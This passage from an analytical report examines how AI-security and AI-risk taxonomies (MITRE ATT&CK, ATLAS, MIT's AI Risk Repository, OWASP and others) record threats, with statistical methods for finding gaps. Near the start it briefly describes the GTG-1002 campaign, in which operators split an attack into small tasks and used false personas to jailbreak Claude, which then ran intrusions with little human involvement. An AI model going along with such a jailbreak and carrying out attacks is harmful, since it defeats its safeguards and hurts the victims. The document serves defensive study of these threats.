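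The next case may follow the same pattern. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), on "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using agentic hacking tools, appeared 17 days after v20. If MITRE keeps to its calendar, the next major release will come in April 2027.

### What fitted and what needed a new technique

MITRE lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques for GTG-1002. Of these, 25 were already in the catalogue, including scanning for vulnerabilities, exploiting a public website, reading passwords from files and copying databases. The existing entries also covered the attackers' access to Claude, under "Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence".

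The one new technique is Generate Content, and it fits GTG-1002 rather badly. MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026) mainly covers material that supports phishing, social engineering or fraud. GTG-1002 gets the label because Claude wrote up what it had found and stolen, which sounds more like internal record-keeping. MITRE also treats the technique as something attackers do before a break-in, but Claude wrote its notes throughout the attack. The technique doesn't require AI either, since the entry for its sub-technique Written Content allows for text that people write by hand or pay someone else to write.

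That sub-technique fits the Mexican case better because the attacker had Claude Code produce forged tax certificates, which MITRE lists as an example. VPN Central also describes the use of AI to do reconnaissance, run commands and work on exploits, all of which ATT&CK covered long before AI could do them.

MITRE's summary describes how GTG-1002's operators broke the attack into small tasks and adopted false personas to get past Claude's safeguards, but none of the 26 techniques covers this. The prompt injection technique in v20 may not cover it either. Willison distinguished prompt injection from jailbreaking, which means getting round a model's safeguards, and GTG-1002 jailbroke a model it could access as a user.

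The summary also mentions lateral movement (moving from one computer to others inside a network), but none of the 26 techniques belongs to that tactic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), by Anthropic's own analysts, counts 30 techniques for the group, including two for lateral movement, remote log-ins over SSH and the exploitation of remote services. The lists probably differ because MITRE works from public reports, while Anthropic could look at the attackers' sessions with Claude. MITRE also warns that a campaign entry contains only a subset of the techniques used.

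V19 had other AI-related additions. SCYTHE's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Just Dropped. Here's What Changed and Why It Matters* names "Query Public AI Services", for example, but MITRE does not assign it to GTG-1002. Counting the new AI-related techniques in v19 would therefore reveal little about how MITRE handled the release's most prominent AI-run campaign.

### What a list of techniques leaves out

Guru and colleagues built Anthropic's attack navigator from the activity of 832 banned accounts, and matched every action they observed to ATT&CK v18. Their method could hardly have produced a much lower match rate, because they chose accounts with enough detail for such matching and extracted techniques from summaries of each account's activity. They would never have recorded behaviour that wasn't a technique as an observation.

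They argue that the most dangerous attackers stand out because their AI links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next, and ATT&CK has no identifier for that. GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques was only weakly correlated with risk (r = 0.27).

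The risk score is Anthropic's own, and Claude graded part of it, so it is not an independent measure of harm. The argument about orchestration also relies heavily on one group. But the basic problem does not depend on the score. If ten people spent three months breaking into one company, and one person with an AI agent used the same 26 techniques to break into thirty companies over a weekend, their technique lists in ATT&CK would be identical.

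This matters to defenders whose procedures assume intruders work at human speed. If a bank's staff take two hours to investigate an alert, they may catch an intruder who needs a day to find the valuable data. An agent that needs 40 minutes would finish before they did, even if the alert came on time and had the correct ATT&CK label.

Technique lists may also become less useful for telling attackers apart. Trend Micro followed two campaigns in Latin America that used AI agents and many of the same well-known hacking tools. It thinks they were probably separate groups, mainly because one worked in Spanish and the other in Portuguese. If attackers let similar models choose their methods, more of them could look alike, though two campaigns are limited evidence for this.

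There is a respectable case for leaving ATT&CK as it is. The security company Positive Technologies argues briefly in *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, "but the underlying actions remain the same". The defence against a stolen password, for example, doesn't depend on whether a person or a model uses it. A technique called "autonomous orchestration" would also be hard to apply, because victims usually see the commands but not whether a person or a model chose them, so analysts would have to guess and their guesses would differ.

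Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing ones, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE. A smaller change would probably bring most of the benefit. MITRE could give campaign entries separate fields for the number of targets, the time from first access to theft, and the decisions that people made themselves. It already records some of this, but in prose, so readers can't sort or compare campaigns by it. Its GTG-1002 entry gives the number of targets and notes "minimal human involvement", and one technique's description records that a person approved the data before exfiltration.

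Many of those fields would have to be marked "unknown". Anthropic could see that a person directed GTG-1002's final downloads, and investigators in the Mexican case recovered records of the attacker's AI use, but most victims will have neither kind of evidence.

### Whether a late entry is a fault

The strongest complaint about ATT&CK's delay has more to do with incident records than with warnings. Before v20, ATT&CK had no technique for prompt injection, so analysts had to use other labels, and the incidents are now scattered across them. The two published mappings of EchoLeak had no technique in common. A chart of prompt injections by ATT&CK technique will start at zero in October 2026 and rise even if attacks do not become more common.

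Delays in updating ATT&CK can also leave defenders unprepared if they use it as a checklist. They could have consulted OWASP's list or ATLAS about prompt injection, but a company that relies on one checklist might not have done so.

However, each entry creates work for its users, and many threats never become significant. Some ATT&CK techniques never appeared in MITRE's later sightings study, even though all of them come from real attacks. A looser rule for inclusion would add more entries like these. Early descriptions also go out of date quickly, as OWASP's rewriting of its prompt injection entry showed.

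Being early doesn't guarantee that anyone uses the entry, either, as EchoLeak's CWE labels showed.

On balance, ATT&CK was not at fault for the 33 months before June 2025. A catalogue of observed attacks can't list an attack before someone observes it, and three other taxonomies had filled the gap by January 2024. ATT&CK is easier to fault for any part of the following year not spent waiting for evidence or a release. By the same standard, ATLAS's 13-month delay deserves more criticism than its length alone would justify, because ATLAS exists to record threats early.

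### Why two threats are not enough

The same catalogue took 49 months to add prompt injection and five or six to add the two AI-run intrusions. Averaging these lags would be misleading because they are far apart and measure different things. Prompt injection needed a new technique, while the intrusions needed a campaign entry that mostly pointed to existing techniques. If the second threat is taken to be autonomous orchestration itself, rather than these two intrusions, it still had no identifier when Guru and colleagues wrote in June 2026, so its lag was still growing.

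Both threats are also famous, so maintainers probably noticed them sooner than most. Both were added to the catalogues, and a study that works backwards from catalogue entries will miss the worst delays, because it leaves out threats that were never added.

A better sample would come from outside the catalogues. Researchers could list the attacks first described in papers, company reports and conference talks in, say, 2023, and draw 100 at random. For each attack, they would record the dates of its first public description, its first documented malicious use, if any, and its entry into each taxonomy. Two people should independently decide whether an entry covers the attack, because a broad technique such as "Exploit Public-Facing Application" can be read to cover many different attacks.

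The analysis has to include the threats that have not entered the catalogue. Suppose that 40 of the 100 had entered ATT&CK by the end of 2026, and that the median lag for those 40 was 14 months. Reporting 14 months would greatly understate the lag, because the typical threat in the sample had gone at least three years without an entry. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, includes each missing threat by recording its lag as at least the time observed so far.

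Entry dates are fairly easy to collect, but researchers would need to check them against archived releases. MITRE's data file for ATLAS gives a creation date for each entry. It dates the tactic Reconnaissance to January 2022, although ATLAS launched in 2021 and its predecessor already had that tactic. ATT&CK has a similar problem, because reissued techniques look new.

The same data could help settle whether early entries are worth having. Researchers could take the ATLAS techniques that had only research evidence when MITRE introduced its maturity grades in September 2025, and count how many are known to have been used in a real attack by September 2028. If most have, ATT&CK's users would have good reason to want a provisional section for techniques that nobody has yet used in an attack. If only a few have, waiting for a real attack before adding an entry would look sensible, at least for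 threats as easy to detect as those in the sample.

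## Comparing AI risk taxonomies with one another to find what they miss

Researchers can date a threat's entry only if somebody has listed the threat. To find out what a taxonomy lacks, they usually look for entries that appear in other lists but not in it. This can't reveal threats missing from every list, although the amount of overlap between lists sometimes allows a rough estimate of how many such threats there are.

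### How MIT merged 74 lists

The AI Risk Repository, run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, covers all kinds of harm from AI, including discrimination and weapons. Attacks on AI systems are a small part of it. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe in *The AI risk repository* how they assembled the repository from other people's taxonomies.

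On 4 April 2024, the reviewers searched an index of academic papers and seven preprint servers for English-language frameworks and taxonomies of AI risk. The search, references and expert suggestions produced 17,288 records. Two people screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their decisions and moved promising records to the front. They stopped when several conditions suggested that few useful records remained, leaving 9,343 unscreened. They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

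The team also had four key papers that the search should have found. Three appeared, but the software had put the fourth several thousand records further down the queue. After the team switched to a different model, each reviewer found it within the first two records. Checking for known papers is sensible, but it can't show whether the search missed papers that nobody knew about.

Since then the team has relied on recommendations. It accepted 22 of the 44 documents it received up to March 2025, and only 9 of the next 78. Perhaps few suitable documents remain, or perhaps people now suggest more unsuitable ones.

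Five of the paper's authors copied the risk categories and subcategories word for word from 74 documents, which produced 1,725 entries. Many of these entries repeat one another, although the paper at one point calls them distinct risks. For instance, more than half of the documents list leaks of private information as a risk.

The team sorted the entries using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They started with an existing taxonomy of risks from language models, by Laura Weidinger and others (2022), and tried to place the entries in its six areas. Entries about security flaws, unsafe AI behaviour and competition between developers did not fit, so the team changed the categories and tried again until all the relevant entries fit. The resulting taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The team adapted a second taxonomy, by Roman Yampolskiy (2016), to record whether a person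 or an AI system causes a risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after the system is put into use.

The 24 subdomains cover 1,506 of the entries, or 87%. The team judged the rest to be too vague or not risks. One person coded each entry, and Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would code the entries the same way. The coders had to choose one category even in hard cases such as AI-generated disinformation, which fits both "Misinformation" and "Malicious actors and misuse".

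### What the sources neglect

The average source covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. The supplement to the preprint *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gives the share of documents that mention each subdomain. The table shows the three most common subdomains, the five least common, and attacks on AI systems.

| Subdomain | Share of documents |
|---|---|
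| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% |
| Compromise of privacy | 56% |
| Security vulnerabilities of AI systems and attacks on them | 34% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 16% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 16% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% |

Slattery and colleagues take the low average coverage as a sign that existing taxonomies are partial and may leave significant gaps. A company that relies on one of them does run that risk, but narrow coverage doesn't make a taxonomy bad. A 2025 paper by Lewis Hammond and others covers only one subdomain because it is entirely about systems of several AI agents. A document that mentions those risks in a single line gets the same credit for that subdomain.

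Multi-agent risks are neglected partly because of timing. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024), the scheme had 23 subdomains in December 2024. The subdomain added since then is presumably multi-agent risks, which is last on the list, and all five documents that cover it date from 2024 or 2025. The merged scheme probably had no category for these risks until new sources described them, even though it already drew on 56 documents.

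The selection rules also limit what a security team can learn from the repository. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about a single category of risk, and neither ATLAS nor the OWASP lists are among the 74 they included. The repository puts data poisoning, prompt injection and model theft in one subdomain, so a team can use it to see that a general taxonomy ignores security, but not to find which attacks ATLAS lacks.

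The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the history of the database:

| Version | Date | Documents added | Risks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | About 770 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | About 300 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | About 600 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | About 200 |

Version 4 appears to be the latest. The rounded additions total more than 1,725, so the team may have removed some entries. The team reviews suggestions twice a year and promises to say on the website if the database becomes a static archive.

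Since Version 2, the number of entries has grown by more than half and the number of subdomains by one. Broad categories can include almost any new risk, so their number would grow slowly even if researchers kept discovering new kinds of attack. The scheme could be nearly complete at that level of detail, but the slow growth in subdomains doesn't establish that.

### Why a crosswalk is better at showing gaps

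The coverage that a crosswalk between two taxonomies appears to show depends on the direction of the mapping. Nearly every ATLAS technique clearly fits in MIT's subdomain for attacks on AI systems, so a crosswalk from ATLAS to MIT would have almost no empty rows, and a reader might conclude that MIT's scheme covers such attacks completely. In the other direction, most of MIT's subdomains, such as environmental harm and declining job quality, would have no ATLAS counterpart.

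Neither result would help a company find out whether its checklist includes the poisoning of an agent's memory. MIT's category is too broad to prompt anyone to test for that attack, and ATLAS was never meant to cover environmental harm.

An empty row in a crosswalk is more informative than a full one, provided that the missing subject is within the taxonomy's scope. A full row only shows that somebody found a match, which could be exact or very loose, so a vendor can reach 100% coverage by accepting loose matches. A useful crosswalk would record whether each match is exact, broader, narrower or partial, and two people would make the matches independently.

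### Sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

Another approach is to list threats in detail and score existing frameworks against the list. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) did this in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* for systems in which several AI agents share tools, memory and tasks. They work with Crew Scaler, an organisation that was applying for non-profit status, and wrote the study in response to a request for information from NIST.

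They began with a technical description of such systems that ran to 86 chapters and thousands of pages. They then had a generative AI model suggest how each component might be attacked or fail, and explain why each threat differed from those already known for a single AI model. This produced about 1,700 candidate threats.

A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the candidate threats, and the team revised or removed those that were redundant, wrong or out of scope. Nguyen and colleagues still put the number at about 1,700 when they next planned a literature search for each threat, so the review can't have removed very many. The final list has 193 "main" threats in nine categories, which suggests that most of the reduction came from grouping.

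Finally, the team scored sixteen frameworks against each threat on a three-point scale. Coverage was weakest for non-determinism, the tendency of AI agents to act differently in the same situation, with a mean score of 1.231. Data leakage had the second-weakest coverage, at 1.340. OWASP's agent security project had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%, and also scored highest for the design phase. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's AI office scored highest for development and operation.

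Together, the sixteen frameworks address 188 of the 193 threats (97%) at least in part, leaving five that none of them cover. On these figures, the main problem for someone building a multi-agent system is that the advice is thin and scattered across many documents, which is easier to fix than having no advice.

### What 65.3% means

The percentage is probably the mean score divided by three. Nguyen and colleagues expected a minimum average of 2, which makes sense on a scale from 1 to 3 but not on one from 0 to 2, where 2 would be a perfect score. If the percentage was calculated this way, the OWASP project's mean was 0.653 × 3 = 1.96, just below the expected minimum. A framework that covered none of the threats would score 1 on each, giving it a "coverage" of 1 / 3 = 33%.

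A fairer percentage would start from the bottom of the scale:

coverage = (mean score − 1) / (3 − 1)

| | Mean score | Mean divided by 3 | Measured from the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A framework that covers nothing | 1.00 | 33% | 0% |
| Non-determinism, all frameworks | 1.231 | 41% | 12% |
| Data leakage, all frameworks | 1.340 | 45% | 17% |
| OWASP's agent project | 1.96 | 65% | 48% |
| Expected minimum | 2.00 | 67% | 50% |

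This reading also explains an apparent contradiction. Nguyen and colleagues report that no framework achieves "majority coverage" of any category, but a framework that really covered 65.3% of all the threats would have to cover at least 65.3% of some category. If overall coverage is 48%, their statement could be true.

The 65.3% could also mean that 126 of the 193 threats had at least partial coverage in the OWASP project. "Majority coverage" would then have to mean full coverage of most threats in a category. Nguyen and colleagues could settle this by publishing the number of threats at each score.

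Those numbers would be useful in any case, because frameworks with the same mean can differ in an important way. A framework that deals briefly with all 193 threats would get 50% on the corrected measure, and so would one that deals fully with half of them and ignores the rest. A company could fill the gaps in the second with another framework, but the first might not help it much with any threat.

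### How far the yardstick decides the result

The scores depend heavily on how Nguyen and colleagues wrote their list of threats. They told the model to leave out threats that NIST's publications already covered. This was reasonable for a study of what is new about multi-agent systems, but it meant that a framework focused on attacks against single models was bound to score badly, however well it covers those attacks.

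Some entries on the list also overlap. One concerns approval screens that hide what a tool will do, and another concerns expandable menus that hide it. A third covers both suggestions that run tools invisibly and chat windows that don't show which tools ran, though each of these also has its own entry. If these five entries count separately, a framework could gain or lose points five times depending on whether it includes one sentence about showing users every tool call.

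The technical description is slanted too. One of its ten parts covers NVIDIA's NeMo, a set of tools for building AI systems, and the reviewer's certificate also came from NVIDIA. The reviewer's main job was to correct or reject the model's suggestions, which is a poor way to find threats the model left out. A second reviewer could at least have shown how much the list depended on one person's judgment.

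Scoring has the same problem when a taxonomy's authors choose the criteria. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) rates Cisco's framework and four alternatives on seven dimensions, including content safety, multi-agent systems and supply chains. Only Cisco's gets "Yes" on every row, as expected given that several rows match its own design principles. ATLAS would have done much better if the table had included rows for "evidence from real attacks" and "strength of evidence".

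At least one rating also looks wrong. Chang and colleagues give ATLAS a "No" for multi-agent systems and tools, but "Partial" would have been fairer, because ATLAS already had the agent techniques from its September release when their report came out in December 2025.

These comparisons are still useful because each threat on which a framework scores badly gives its maintainers a concrete suggestion to accept or reject. The totals are much less reliable, as with the 93 threats that researchers in Montréal compared with ATLAS. For a more neutral ranking, people unconnected with any of the frameworks would need to finalize a list of threats before reading the frameworks, perhaps drawing on attacks on working systems.

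### Estimating what is on no list

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. They later catch a second batch and see what share of it has marks. If 60% of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about 60% of all the fish. The method is called capture–recapture, and it can be applied to two lists of threats in the same way:

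estimated total = (threats on list A × threats on list B) / threats on both

Suppose list A has 60 threats, list B has 50, and 30 are on both. List A contains 30 of B's 50 threats, or 60%. If B is a fair sample of all threats, A also contains about 60% of all threats, so the total is about 60 / 0.6 = 100. The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different threats, so about 20 are on neither.

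This estimate is imprecise even under ideal conditions. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 84 to 115 for the total number of threats, so about 4 to 35 could be missing.

The more serious problem is that the formula assumes the lists are independent. Taxonomy authors read one another's work, and good authors borrow from it. Suppose B's maintainers copy 15 more entries from A. B now has 65 threats and shares 45 with A, so the estimated total falls to 60 × 65 / 45 = 87. The two lists still contain 80 different threats, but the estimated number missing has dropped from 20 to 7, although nobody has discovered a new threat. If B copied all of A's entries, the estimated number missing would be zero.

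Lists can overlap too much without any copying, because some threats are famous and others are obscure. Suppose there are 100 threats, half of them famous. Each list has a 90% chance of including each famous threat and a 10% chance of including each obscure one. Both lists would have about 50 entries, and they would share about 41:

50 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 41

The estimated total would be 50 × 50 / 41 = 61. The two lists contain 59 different threats between them, so the formula implies that two are missing when 41 actually are. This situation is probably normal in AI security, because every author already knows about prominent threats such as prompt injection.

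MIT's data allow a small trial on real documents, using subdomains instead of single threats, because Slattery and colleagues record which subdomains each document covers. Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy and the 2021 paper that preceded it each cover 13 subdomains, apparently the same ones. An overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and others (2023) covers six. A literature review by Tom Everitt and others (2018) on the safety of AI with human-level general ability covers five.

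| Documents compared | Subdomains in each | Shared | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger 2022 and Weidinger 2021 | 13 and 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Weidinger 2022 and Hendrycks 2023 | 13 and 6 | 3 | 26 |
| Weidinger 2022 and Everitt 2018 | 13 and 5 | 0 | Impossible to calculate |

The true number of risk subdomains is at least 24, the number in MIT's scheme. Comparing the two Weidinger papers gives an estimate of only 13, because one grew out of the other. The comparison with Hendrycks gives 26, which looks accurate, but it would have given 39 if the lists had shared one fewer subdomain. Everitt's review covers different subjects from Weidinger's taxonomy, so there is no overlap from which to calculate an estimate. The estimate is therefore too low when one list borrows from another, and can be far too high when the lists are specialised.

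### What counts as the same threat

An analyst has to decide which entries match before using the formula. OWASP has one entry for prompt injection, while ATLAS divides it into a technique and several sub-techniques. The analyst could count that as one shared threat or several.

Matching risks by name is also unreliable. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer to a model that leaks its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Counting those as a match would overstate the overlap and make the estimate too low. Missing a match because two authors used different names for the same risk would have the opposite effect.

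Small differences in judgment have large effects. The table uses the same lists of 60 and 50 threats, but with a strict analyst who rejects ten of the 30 matches and a lenient one who accepts ten more:

| Analyst | Shared | Different threats on the lists | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 90 | 150 | 60 |
| Original | 30 | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| Lenient | 40 | 70 | 75 | 5 |

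An honest estimate would need an agreed level of detail, two people matching entries independently, and a range instead of a single number.

More lists help somewhat. With three or more, statisticians can allow for borrowing between particular pairs, though not for a blind spot that all the lists have in common. The statistician Anne Chao developed a simple estimate of the minimum number missing:

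missing = (threats on exactly one list)² / (2 × threats on exactly two lists)

If many threats appear on only one list, others are probably missing from every list. A formula based on this idea estimates zero missing subdomains when applied to MIT's 24, because each of them appears in at least two documents. That result is an artefact of the grouping. The team formed subdomains from themes in the documents, so a risk that only one document mentioned was likely to be placed in a broader category. A meaningful estimate would require merging the duplicates among the 1,725 underlying entries and counting the risks that only one document mentions.

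A related method, the Good–Turing estimate, suits a stream of attack reports better than a set of lists. If a team labels the main technique in each of 200 reports and 12 techniques occur only once, the chance that the next report's main technique is one not yet seen is about 12 / 200 = 6%. The estimate covers only attacks that people notice and report.

### The record in software

Software engineers have used these methods for decades. Stephen Eick and colleagues applied capture–recapture to software inspections in *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding* (1992). Several reviewers read the same design document independently, and the overlap in the faults they find gives an estimate of how many remain. A manager can use the estimate to decide whether the document needs another inspection.

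Capture-recapture has had mixed results in software inspections. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000), Lionel Briand and colleagues compared estimates with the actual numbers of defects. With too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and it could greatly underestimate the number of defects. They recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In *Capture–Recapture in Software Inspections After 10 Years Research* (2004), Håkan Petersson and colleagues reviewed the first ten years of research and found that most evaluations favoured the same version, but that experience from practical use was still needed.

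Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied similar estimates to fuzzing, a form of automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. The paper treats new program behaviour as a biologist would treat new species. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), by Böhme and colleagues, found that the usual estimates of the remaining risk are much too low for many fuzzing tools. These tools learn from earlier inputs and concentrate on promising ones, so their inputs are not a random sample. Security researchers also concentrate on whatever has recently worked, so estimates based on their reports could have the same bias.

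No one appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate for AI risks or attacks on AI. The method is less suited to them than to software inspection, where everyone reads the same document and the number of faults stays fixed during the review. New AI products bring new threats, so an estimate based on taxonomies from 2023 and 2026 would mix threats that the earlier taxonomies missed with threats that did not exist in 2023.

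The method is more likely to work on a single AI product. A company could ask five teams, working separately, to list ways of attacking the same agent at an agreed level of detail. It could then use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many all five had missed. To test the estimate, the company could plant ten flaws beforehand. If the overlap implied that the teams had found 95% of the flaws, but they had found only six of the ten planted ones, the company would know that the estimate was too optimistic.

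## Sorting recorded AI incidents into taxonomies

Researchers can also test a taxonomy by sorting recorded events into it instead of comparing it with other lists. For AI, many use the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases ranging from self-driving car crashes to deepfake scams. The results depend partly on how the database's editors define an incident and on who assigns the labels.

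### How a news report becomes an incident

The AI Incident Database collects published reports, mostly from the news media, and its editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give its working definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, for example, counted as near harm.

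*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed two further categories. An "issue" is a danger that has not yet led to an event. A "variant" is a repeat of a known incident, with the same system and much the same cause and harm. The variant category means editors don't have to research every repetition from scratch.

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives totals of 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, or about four reports per incident. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues have since updated *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) with a count of more than 1,500 entries as of July 2026.

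The number of reports mostly reflects press interest. Incidents are better units to count, but they vary enormously in size. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that editors could treat this as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. It is also unclear when the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care.

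### Sorting by cause and by harm

The AI Incident Database has no official taxonomy. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it hosts several because its founders assumed that reasonable people might classify the same incident differently. Its *List of taxonomies* includes the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF), which covers technical causes, and a taxonomy of harms from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It also includes two taxonomies from MIT's AI Risk Repository, one for causes and one for kinds of risk.

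Suppose a facial recognition system wrongly matches a man to a security video and the police arrest him. An analyst might label the incident like this:

| Taxonomy | What it sorts by | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Technical cause | Goal: face recognition (known). Technology: neural network (potential). Failure: biased training data (potential) |
| MIT, causal | Who caused it, whether on purpose, and when | AI system, unintentional, after deployment |
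| CSET | Harm | Violation of human rights, already occurred, in law enforcement |
| MIT, domain | Kind of risk | Unequal performance across groups |

The CSET label is the easiest to support, because the arrest is in the news report. News reports usually don't give the technical cause, so GMF lets analysts mark a label as "known" or "potential". Analysts using MIT's causal scheme record whether a person or an AI system was responsible, but here the software made the match and an officer decided to act on it. The last label would need evidence that the system works worse for people like this man. One wrong match can't show that, so "lack of capability or robustness" might be a safer label.

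GMF analysts use earlier incidents to help fill in missing facts. According to *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022), they first label the system's goal, then use past incidents with the same goal to infer its likely technology and cause of failure. This is sensible when a report has few details, but an early wrong guess could spread to later cases. For example, if analysts blamed biased data for the first ten face recognition failures, they would be more likely to blame it for the eleventh.

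Most incidents also lacked these labels in 2024, when Paeth and colleagues counted 214 with CSET labels and 188 with GMF labels out of more than 750. A count of harms by CSET label therefore covers only the incidents that somebody chose to label, which may not be typical. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* describes a program that fills this gap by using a language model to label the database's reports with MIT's risk categories and a severity scale based on CSET's taxonomy.

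### Whether coders agree

In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an engineer at Meta independently sorted 20 incidents into six classes of AI failure and agreed on every one. The engineer saw only the definitions and the incident descriptions, which is good practice. But the sample is small. Two people who agree on only 86% of incidents in the long run would still agree on all 20 about one time in twenty.

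The two coders also agreed on a debatable choice. In two incidents, a model invented legal advice or citations, and both coders labelled the consequence, legal liability, rather than the cause, hallucination. Two analysts used to CWE, which classifies weaknesses by root cause, might have agreed just as perfectly on hallucination.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) covers a related task, sorting how organisations responded to incidents. Agreement between two people had a kappa of 0.76, while a language model's agreement with them had kappas of 0.84 and 0.88. A model can agree more with each person than they agree with each other if each has a few unusual habits that the model doesn't share. Agreement was much lower for some categories, with a kappa of only 0.17 between the two people for protections against conflicts of interest.

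Bieringer and colleagues developed a form for reporting AI security incidents, which has become the basis for a standard from the European body ETSI. Different people picked out similar topics when they used the form, but ChatGPT was "of limited use" for tagging incidents. The other study's better result for responses could come from a newer model or an easier task, so neither study shows how far to trust the labels in MIT's tracker.

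### A taxonomy that fitted all 133 incidents

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) proposes nine categories of AI threat, containing 53 specific threats, to help companies estimate their financial losses. Huwyler tested the taxonomy by sorting 133 incidents reported in the AI Incident Database between 30 May and 17 November 2025, and found that all of them fitted the taxonomy.

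| Category | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
| Unreliable Outputs | 36 | 27% |
| Supply Chain | 7 | 5% |
| The other six categories together | 9 | 7% |

A perfect fit is weak evidence because very poor taxonomies can achieve it too. A scheme with two categories, "somebody meant harm" and "nobody did", would fit all 133 incidents. Huwyler's two largest categories are nearly as broad. Misuse includes deepfakes, disinformation, prompt injection and the use of AI tools without an employer's approval. Unreliable Outputs includes false statements, bad summaries and unsafe content. Huwyler doesn't say what would have counted as a failure to fit. He had also already used the same database to help decide which threats to include.

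The test also provides little evidence about the six categories that have only nine incidents between them. Some of their boundaries look hard to draw. For example, a company that downloads a model with a hidden backdoor could classify the incident as Poisoning, which includes a "tainted open-source model", or as Supply Chain, which includes a "compromised pre-trained model".

The paper's sample is also somewhat unclear. The methods section describes incidents from 2019 to 2025 and lists Unreliable Outputs and Biases as the most common failures. The results cover less than six months of 2025, and there Misuse is by far the most common failure and few cases involve bias. The two passages may describe different stages of the work.

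The test would be much more informative if independent coders labeled the same incidents and their agreement was corrected for chance. The correction matters because two categories are so large that two people assigning labels at random in Huwyler's proportions would agree about 45% of the time (0.61² + 0.27² + 0.05² ≈ 0.45). If real coders agreed on 80% of incidents, kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, would be (0.80 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) = 0.64.

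The coders could also mark each fit as clear, strained or absent. Similarly, the three voting language models in OWASP's incident classifier could mark a record "out of scope", according to *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026). Including a few events that clearly don't belong, such as an ordinary power cut, would show whether coders were willing to reject anything.

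Finally, they could sort the same 133 incidents with a rival scheme, such as MIT's. If MIT's categories also fitted every case, the two schemes would have equal coverage, and the choice between them would depend on agreement and detail. An older version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* put 426 incidents in its domain for malicious actors, 329 of them under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. A bank would learn more from that breakdown than from a single total for misuse. Huwyler's 53 threats could provide similar detail, but the published results are given only for the nine categories.

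### What companies accept, what goes wrong and what researchers study

The incidents in the database look very different from the flaws that AI companies ask outsiders to report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. These policies tell security researchers how to report a flaw and whether the company pays for reports. The study found no reporting channel at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws.

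They compared the policies with 320 incidents involving companies in the sample and with papers from four major security conferences. They screened 359 papers and kept 260, removing those on other subjects, such as using AI to detect attacks.

Policies and incidents differ most on model output. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation another 15%, but only 5% of companies accept reports of such problems. Only one of the seven policy statements on hallucination accepts reports of it. In contrast, nine of ten statements on model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, accept reports. Yet model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) together made up less than 10% of incidents.

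The papers are closer to the policies. More than half of the papers concern adversarial examples, poisoning or model extraction. But the companies' policies differ from the research in that they most consistently accept flaws defined by their result, such as access to another customer's data, however the attacker got it. Only five policy statements mention adversarial examples.

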